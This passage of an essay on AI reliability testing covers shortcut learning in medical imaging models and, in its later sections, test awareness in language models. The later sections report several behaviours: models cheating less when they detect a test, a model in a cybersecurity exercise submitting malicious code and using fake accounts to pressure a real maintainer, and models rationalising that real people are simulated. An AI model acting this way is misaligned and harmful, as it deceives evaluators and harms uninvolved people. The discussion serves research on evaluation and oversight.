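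That comparison is convincing partly because the opaque model in it has the better tests. A patient usually can't tell whether the tests covered the right kinds of case, and sometimes the testers can't either. Three claims about explanation methods therefore need separating: that they are useful for designing tests, that nobody can design adequate tests without them, and that nobody can confirm a system's reliability without them. Ferrario and Loi say little about test design. A system can have an excellent record on badly designed tests, often because it relies on shortcuts.

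### How a shortcut survives a test

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Suppose two hospitals supply the X-rays for training and testing a diagnostic model, and half of the patients are ill. The hospitals use one scanner for 95% of ill patients and another for 95% of healthy ones, and each scanner prints its own label in the corner of the image. A model that reads only the label then scores 95% on the test. At a hospital that assigns patients to the two scanners regardless of illness, the label is unrelated to the disease, and the model scores 50%.

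More testing at the original hospitals won't reveal that the model relies on the label. With 10,000 images from there, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 94.6% to 95.4%, but that accuracy only measures how well the label predicts the disease. Testing at a new hospital might not reveal the problem either. The model's accuracy anywhere equals the share of images in which label and disease match, so at a hospital with similar labeling habits it could be 90%, and testers would probably blame the difference on older patients or worse images.

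Testers who suspect that a model relies on the scanner label can check without looking inside it. Suppose the label and the disease disagree in 50 of 1,000 test images. A model that reads the label gets all 50 wrong, while a model that detects the disease with 95% accuracy gets 47 or 48 of them right. Both models score 95% overall, but testers can tell them apart by their results on those 50 images, which are already in the test set. However, testers are unlikely to sort images by scanner label without a reason, and an X-ray has many other features that a model could use as a shortcut. Explanation methods would be most valuable if they showed testers which features to suspect.

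### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It usually ranked X-rays with pneumonia above those without it, but its AUC fell from 0.931 on new patients from the same two sites to 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

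Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would achieve an AUC of 0.861, higher than the network's result in Indiana.

Splitting the original test results by hospital was as informative as testing the network in Indiana. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Recognising the hospital doesn't help the network rank patients who all come from the same one, so these figures better measure how well it detected signs of disease in the lungs. By this standard, it did no worse in Indiana than at the original hospitals. Anyone who had the test data and knew where each X-ray came from could have discovered that the combined figure of 0.931 was misleading.

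To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues retrained the network on samples of 20,000 patients in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia rate in the training sample | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the network used the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut whenever this improved its predictions.

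Explanation methods played a smaller part. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and NIH. Their heat maps of the regions it used highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to distinguish left from right. But these maps were of the network that recognised hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. They would also have been a poor guide to fixing the problem, because a network could have identified the hospital without the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

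Researchers found another shortcut by looking at the images themselves. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department without error. The researchers then noticed that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%), so even a network that a hospital trains only for its own use could learn to use the scanner to predict pneumonia.

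### COVID-19 and the markers on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected people from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a network of this kind. The positive cases were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from an NIH collection of more than 112,000. The network did well on new images from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on images from its own sources and badly on the others.

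Testing on external data showed that something was wrong, but not what. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some innocent causes. Simpler models had the same problem, and it remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then made saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influence an output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the picture, the left and right markers, and arrows drawn on the published images. The team also trained networks to make X-rays of uninfected people look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs, as they should have, but also the markers and the image borders.

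DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspicion by swapping the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected person. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected person and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, hardly any had as large an effect. Moving an uninfected person's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive cases, multiplied the odds by about 700.

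In this case, the saliency maps did show people where to look, and the swap showed that the markers mattered. But there were other ways to get the same idea. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images in each collection, which requires no model, and the difference in markers was easy to see. Anyone who knew how the developers had assembled their data could also have predicted some shortcut like this before training began.

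DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. They argue that testing on external data can miss a shortcut that works in more than one place. In both of their datasets, for example, patients' positions differed between positive and negative cases, and networks could recognise a patient's sex. If more men than women were infected everywhere, a network could gain accuracy by recognising men.

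This is a good reason to distrust a single external test, but a weaker reason to require explanation methods. A map that highlights the chest doesn't show whether the network has found signs of infection or signs that the patient is male. Measuring accuracy separately for men and women would show how much the network depends on the difference between them.

### The asthma rule

Medical treatment can create the same shortcut in every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapse could do well wherever the test patients have already been treated, but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients in an emergency department.

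*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of misleading treatment data, a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's features. But a program that learned readable rules had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had treated them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk, it would have withheld the care that kept their risk low.

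The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features, each of which doctors can inspect as a graph. On a dataset of 14,199 patients, its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy in that comparison. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspected had the same cause. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning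 for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds that nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

This case is a stronger argument for explanation than the X-ray cases are. The predictions were correct, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem at any number of hospitals, as long as they all treated asthma patients the same way.

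Defenders of the Validation View answer that nobody had tested the networks for the task the researchers intended. Predicting deaths under the usual care could help a hospital find patients who need more care, but it doesn't show who can safely go home. Deleting the asthma rule doesn't fix this, because every patient's outcome reflects some treatment, and the repaired model would still underestimate the danger to other patients who had received unusually good care. Doctors who can read the model may become too confident that they have found all such problems.

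The answer is right about what went wrong, but the researchers already knew what they wanted the predictions for, and the mismatch became obvious only when they saw a readable rule. A trial might also have exposed it, but by harming patients with asthma. It would have been safer to run the networks without acting on their output and look for patients whom the networks rated as low-risk but whose doctors had chosen intensive care. The researchers could also have changed the asthma entry in each record from yes to no and seen the predicted risk rise. The dataset had only 46 features per patient, so a computer could have quickly repeated this test for every feature without access to the inside of the network.

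Changing one entry at a time is close to an explanation method, since it shows what in the input affected the output, but a tester only has to be able to run the system. A doctor also has to understand the entries well enough to see that a result is absurd. Cinà and colleagues point out that a glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning but a single pixel has none. A heat map that highlights a kidney doesn't show whether the program recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. This may be why people found the asthma pattern by reading a rule, while DeGrave and colleagues had to follow up their maps with experiments.

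### Do explanations expose faults that nobody suspected?

A fair way to test whether explanation methods can reveal faults is to plant a fault in a model, hide it from the people using the explanations, and see whether they find it. Researchers began with a more basic question, whether saliency maps depend on the model at all.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed two checks. In one, testers replace a trained network's parameters with random numbers and make the saliency map again. In the other, they train a network on data with shuffled labels, so there is nothing sensible to learn. If a map explains the model, it should change a lot in both checks. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the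 methods fully passed. For most of the methods, the map of a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned from correct labels or random ones.

The checks also have a weakness, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the images. A method called guided backpropagation passed on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still lists it among the methods that do not depend on the model's parameters. Developers continue to use the checks. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a new image classifier called HiT changed greatly when its developers randomised the parameters. This result shows that the maps depend on the model, but it does not show that anyone could use them to find an unknown fault.

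Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in image classifiers. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a shortcut to one class of images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many it now put in the shortcut's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of the images switched to that class and sound if fewer than 10% did.

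They then compared each saliency map with an ideal one that marked only the shortcut. For dog photographs with a hospital tag, the average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was as follows:

| Method | Map of a faulty network | Map of a sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

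The maps marked the tag in faulty networks, but they marked it nearly as strongly in networks that ignored it, and the plain gradient marked it more strongly in these than in the faulty ones. An engineer could not have told from such a map which kind of network it came from. The methods did better on hand X-rays, where the figures for integrated gradients were 0.67 and 0.46. If the engineer looked only at images without the tag, the maps had no tag to mark. The maps of faulty and sound networks did differ somewhat on these images, but in practice an engineer has one network and no sound one to compare it with. The methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blur, even when the investigators knew what to look for.

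In the second part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4, and those who also saw any of three kinds of explanation gave it a 3. The explanations made people more doubtful, but a 3 means indecision, and with one kind of explanation the sound classifier got a 3 too. People clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, only if they had been warned and saw concept-based explanations. That method measures how much a network depends on a concept someone chose in advance, such as stripes, so it is of little use to a person who doesn't already suspect something.

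The study covered only image models, and not everybody accepted its conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way of scoring explanation methods and concluded that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But in 2025 Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI, still acknowledged that explanations can be inaccurate and that different methods may give inconsistent results.

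Even a mediocre fault detector has some value. Suppose that one in five models with good test scores has a hidden shortcut, and that an inspection flags 60% of these models and 30% of the others. A flag raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 33%, which gives a developer ample reason to run an experiment. If the inspection doesn't flag the model, the probability falls only to 12.5%, so a patient who hears that developers inspected the model and found nothing wrong learns rather little.

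Adebayo and colleagues determined which networks were faulty by adding the shortcut and observing the output. Testing how well an explanation method detects faults requires an independent way of identifying them, such as this one. This counts against the claim that nobody can confirm a system's reliability without explanation methods. If that claim were true, nobody could confirm that the explanation methods were reliable either. This difficulty is related to Durán and Jongsma's regress argument.

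### Tests that need only the system's behaviour

Swapping the markers on two X-rays is an example of testing with altered inputs. Testers change something that should make no difference and measure whether the output changes. They don't need new labels, because the patient's condition stays the same. But they need an idea of what to change, and the altered image must look realistic enough that the network isn't just reacting to the editing. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this with their 1,000 random patches.

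Testers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that respond to a single property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast, and applies them to collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If a detective can separate positive from negative cases better than chance, a diagnostic network could use the same property. The detectives found both shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A detective finds only the property it was built for, so this method only checks for shortcuts that testers already suspect.

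Testing at new sites and across subgroups can reveal a wider range of shortcuts because testers don't have to know in advance which shortcut to look for. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, researchers trained several models on a British collection and tested them on patients from Leeds and from a Spanish hospital. They examined how performance varied with demographic factors and smoking history. They also made a version of the Leeds data in which other kinds of pneumonia counted as positive cases. A model that did better on this version than on the original would probably be detecting pneumonia in general rather than COVID-19.

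A model can perform worse on new patients even within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model that had an AUC of 0.76 on test patients from one institution. On another 5,893 patients from the same institution, whose X-rays came from a period that ended almost a year later, the AUC was 0.67. To investigate the difference, they redrew the training set from the original patients 200 times and measured how well the resulting models performed.

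Retraining a network can also reveal what a test left undetermined. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so they can produce several versions of a network by changing only those starting numbers. The versions may score the same on the ordinary test but perform differently on other images. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. In one of their examples, the results of networks for diabetic retinopathy varied more between versions on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

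This method is attractive because it can work without an answer key. If two versions disagree about a photograph, at least one is wrong, and testers know they need more cases of that kind. Agreement is less informative. In the scanner label example, every version would probably learn to read the label, so they would all agree at the new hospital while being wrong half the time.

All of these tests also depend on a system behaving the same way under test as in use, which is doubtful for some language models.

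### Choosing what to test

Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial and to choose which variables to balance between the trial groups. If an explanation indicates that a risk model depends heavily on kidney function, for example, investigators can make sure kidney disease is equally common among patients treated with and without the model. Cinà and colleagues also think explanations can help reveal worse results for particular groups of patients.

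DeGrave and colleagues' use of saliency maps supports the claim that explanations are useful for designing tests. Rejecting a model because of an explanation alone is riskier. A developer who rejected every dog classifier whose map marked the hospital tag would have rejected sound ones. If a map looks suspicious, it is better to alter the marked feature and measure the effect before rejecting the model.

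Whether people need explanations to design adequate tests is harder to decide. They could have found the faults in all three medical cases by other means, such as sorting results by hospital, averaging images or changing one entry at a time. But the right test is easy to name once the fault is known. The chest pain pattern went unnoticed for about two decades, although the researchers were worried about exactly this kind of problem. Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can prevent them from working in new settings. He prefers models that people can read from the start over both explanation methods and reliabilism. The asthma case supports him where the inputs are entries in a health record, but less so where they are photographs or X-rays, because individual pixels mean nothing on their own.

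Broad testing makes explanations less necessary because it can detect a fault without identifying it. The IDx-DR investigators recruited patients at ten clinics where novices took the photographs. Any shortcut that stopped working under those conditions would have lowered the system's sensitivity or specificity, whether or not anybody had thought of it. But a trial can detect only faults that appear under the conditions it includes and affect what it measures. To catch the asthma problem, investigators would have to study what happens to patients when a hospital acts on the predictions.

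Ferrario and Loi are therefore right that testers can confirm reliability without explanation methods, if the tests match the intended use. Developers who never use these methods will probably miss some faults they could easily have found, so a patient has some reason to be glad when developers have used them. But the patient learns more from hearing that the system worked in similar clinics, on patients of the same sex and age.

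An inspection can do more to undermine trust than to support it. If developers find that a retinal system relies on the camera's label, and confirm this by changing the label, patients at a clinic with a different camera should not trust the system, however good its record. If the inspection finds nothing, that does not make up for a poor record, and a system that has not been tested at a clinic with a different camera still needs testing there.

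## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A test record is evidence about later use only if the system treats test cases as it will treat real ones. For most medical products, nobody needs to check this. A drug cannot detect a clinical trial, and IDx-DR runs the same computation on a photograph whether or not experts will grade it. Other software can behave differently when it is tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed.

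Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately. A large language model can develop something similar in training without anyone intending it, because it processes the text of each test case and may detect that the text resembles an exam or a staged scenario. Test awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It makes a test record misleading only if the model also behaves differently when it recognises a test.

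Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the test cases and never fails on those, but fails with probability *q* on the other test cases and in real use. Testers then measure a failure rate of (1 − *a*)*q*. If they see no failures in *n* cases, the upper limit on *q* is about

3/((1 − *a*)*n*)

instead of 3/*n*. After 500 cases without a failure, the limit is 0.6% if the model recognised none of them and 6% if it recognised 90%. If it recognised them all, the record is no evidence about *q* at any length.

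### Measuring test awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell it is being tested is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations. Current models are far more capable, so humans probably no longer lead.

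Models also mention being tested without being asked about it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus remarked on being tested during an information retrieval task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often work out the exact purpose of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Counting such remarks is easy, but it misses cases where a model recognizes a test and doesn't say so.

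Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does. To find out, testers have to compare its behaviour with and without a sign that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that included a chance to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

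The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. They may understate the problem, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the extra line. They may also overstate it, because the model could have learned from the line that cheating would spoil the measurement, and a model that stops cheating for that reason is doing what its user wants. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other planted scenarios but did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task, which is a less ambiguous sign of trouble.

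### The AISI incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

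Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. It was in a test, as it believed, but the test did not include those people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped it. During a long task, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. When the model resumed, a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. The team also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

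After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task with all 16 statements in place, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 25 out of 25 means the true rate is probably above 89%. Adding a section that told the model not to attack was much more effective, but the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

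Testers who had only questioned Mythos 5 would therefore have been reassured by its answers and wrong about how it behaved. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

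Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to claim that the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of those they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it finish its task. If they are right, testers cannot assume that a model is simply reporting what it inferred when it says it is in a simulation.

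### Why the newer models' results are hard to interpret

The team ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, several times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and looked at the reasons models gave when they did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
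| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 may not mean that Anthropic's training succeeded, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the team asked afterwards. The newer models may have learned to leave strangers alone, or to do so only when somebody might be judging them. The team could not tell which explanation was right. XenoSpectrum's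 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree.

Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised almost every test. If Mythos 5.1 were harmless whenever it recognised a test and as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it did not, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of its runs as tests. If it had recognised only 80%, the remaining 60 runs should have produced about 36 attempts, but there was only one. Counting the runs in which the model wrote down no suspicion could therefore largely show whether test awareness explains the improvement, if models always wrote their suspicions down. They probably do not, since Mythos 5 identified the test far more often when asked than it did unprompted.

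Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may attack because it expects no real consequences. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people.

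GPT-5.5 had a 0% attack rate, but its written reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might have gone ahead. Testers who only counted attacks would miss this risk too.

### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many texts from tests and many from real use, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. A new text's position along this direction indicates how strongly the model represents it as a test, whether or not its output mentions testing.

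Nguyen and colleagues found such a direction in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and it correctly picked out existing safety tests as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it covered distinguished internally between tests and real use at some of their layers. A distinction of this kind might have no effect on behaviour, so researchers also intervene. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the direction that indicates a test, they replace *h* with

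*h* − *λv*

while the model works, where *λ* sets the strength of the change. They then repeat the test and count failures again. If failures become more common, the original record was probably too favourable. As a control, they can make changes of the same size in random directions, because any interference with a model may degrade its behaviour.

Hua and colleagues (2025) checked whether this works in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to write code in one style when it recognised a test and in another style in ordinary use. Weakening the model's representation of a test made it write in its ordinary style even when an obvious sign of a test was present. They had calculated the direction they weakened from the model before this training, so the result did not depend on knowing the fault in advance. This is a much better result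 than saliency maps achieved with planted shortcuts, although a coding habit is very different from a disposition to harm people.

Anthropic applied a similar method to a commercial model in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's tests and risks. Weakening the representations associated with tests made misbehaviour more common in some scenarios, but the model still generally behaved no worse than its predecessors. Test awareness had therefore made Sonnet 4.5 look better behaved than it was, but did not account for all of its improvement. AISI could not reach this kind of conclusion for the newer models.

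The newest published figures are less useful. They come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal sign of test awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit's results for test awareness.

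Weakening a model's representation of being tested may not remove its test awareness. If researchers find the direction to weaken by comparing exam questions with real conversations, it may capture the format of an exam instead of the idea of a test. A model may also represent tests in more than one way, and suppressing one representation may leave the others intact. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that recognising a test is not a single ability. If failures do not increase after the intervention, either the model was not relying on test awareness or the intervention failed to suppress that awareness.

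Even so, the case for internal inspection is stronger here than it was for shortcuts. Testers can expose a shortcut from outside by changing the camera, the hospital or a marker on an X-ray. They can vary the content of a test in the same way here, but a sufficiently perceptive model might recognise every test it is given before release. Ferrario and Loi's view that testers can measure reliability without explanation methods assumes that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. Inspection is one of the few ways to check this before a language model is released.

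### More realistic tests

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring cars on the road, without reading the software. Testers of language models can likewise try to make tests look like real use, or measure real use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from simulations based on records of the company's own use of Codex.

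Models sometimes suspect that real tasks are tests, so even a perfectly realistic test would sometimes raise suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. This suggests that a sensible standard is for a model to suspect a test about as rarely as it suspects real work. That standard only counts suspicions the model voices, so developers would do well to compare its internal readings in tests and real work too.

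It is difficult to hide a test from an agent that can explore its surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had identified the institute by name from inside a closed test environment, despite countermeasures. Realism also conflicts with safety, because the most convincing way to simulate the internet is to connect the model to it, and such a connection allowed Mythos 5 to reach real people. Anthropic has described the opposite mistake in its own cybersecurity tests, where it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

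Monitoring a model in real use solves the problem of it recognising tests, provided that it cannot detect the monitoring. But the failures that monitoring reveals may already have harmed people. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

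### Medical systems built on language models

This problem could affect chatbots that give medical advice, or agents that renew prescriptions, if they are built on language models. It doesn't give patients a new reason to doubt IDx-DR.

A system's ability to tell that it is being tested would affect some results more than others. A model can easily recognise the medical examination questions that researchers often use, but recognising them does not supply knowledge it lacks, so a high score still shows that it can answer such questions. The score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when a patient presses it for an unsuitable drug, or when it could finish a long task sooner by not consulting a physician. Mythos 5 gave the right answers about its target and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises, so it gives medical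 developers a reason to look for a similar gap between answers and behaviour but does not show that any medical product has one.

Because doctors can behave better when they know they are being watched, medical researchers send actors to them as unannounced patients and compare the care the actors receive with what good practice requires. Developers could test a medical language model in the same way by placing invented cases with known answers among real ones, in the same format.

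Pilots such as those in Utah have an advantage over benchmarks because the cases come from real patients. They could lose this advantage if the system's instructions mentioned that a physician would check every prescription, because the instructions would no longer mention this in the later stages, when most prescriptions take effect unchecked. A regulator could require the instructions to stay the same at every stage. Limits that ordinary code enforces, such as Nolla's list of approved treatments, apply whether or not the model treats a case as a test.

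## Do results from before release hold in actual use?

IDx-DR runs the same computation in a trial and in a clinic, but the clinic may have a different camera, less experienced staff or patients with other illnesses. Any such difference between test cases and later cases is called a distribution shift. Some shifts change what a result means without making the system worse, and anyone who knows about them can correct for them with arithmetic. Others can make a good test record useless.

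### Kinds of distribution shift

Let *X* again be a patient's data, and *Y* be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so P(*Y*) changes. Within each group, ill or healthy, the data still have the same distribution as in the test, so P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same.

In a covariate shift, P(*X*) changes but P(*Y* | *X*) does not. For example, a clinic with many older patients gets a larger share of cloudy photographs because more of its patients have cataracts, but a given photograph indicates the same risk as before.

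In a concept shift, P(*Y* | *X*) changes, so the same data indicate a different risk. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics to everyone with a fever as a precaution, an order for antibiotics becomes weaker evidence of a serious infection. Real changes often combine all of these kinds of shift.

A prevalence shift is the easiest to work through. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial in which about 24% of the participants had the disease. At a clinic where only 5% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity give very different results for 1,000 patients:

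| | 24% are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 209 | 44 |
| Ill, negative result | 31 | 6 |
| Healthy, positive result | 71 | 88 |
| Healthy, negative result | 689 | 862 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 75% | 33% |
| Share of negative results that are wrong | 4.3% | 0.7% |

At the second clinic, two out of three patients with a positive result see a specialist unnecessarily, although the system is as good as it was in the trial. Negative results are more reliable there, with fewer than one in 100 wrong. Stated probabilities also need to be corrected for how common the illness is. If a system is calibrated for a population in which 24% are ill, a patient with a stated risk of 50% has an actual risk of only about 14% in a population in which 5% are ill.

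These corrections need only an estimate of how common the disease is, not a new test. But they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Where a disease is rare, the people who have it may also be at an earlier stage that is harder to recognise, which would lower sensitivity.

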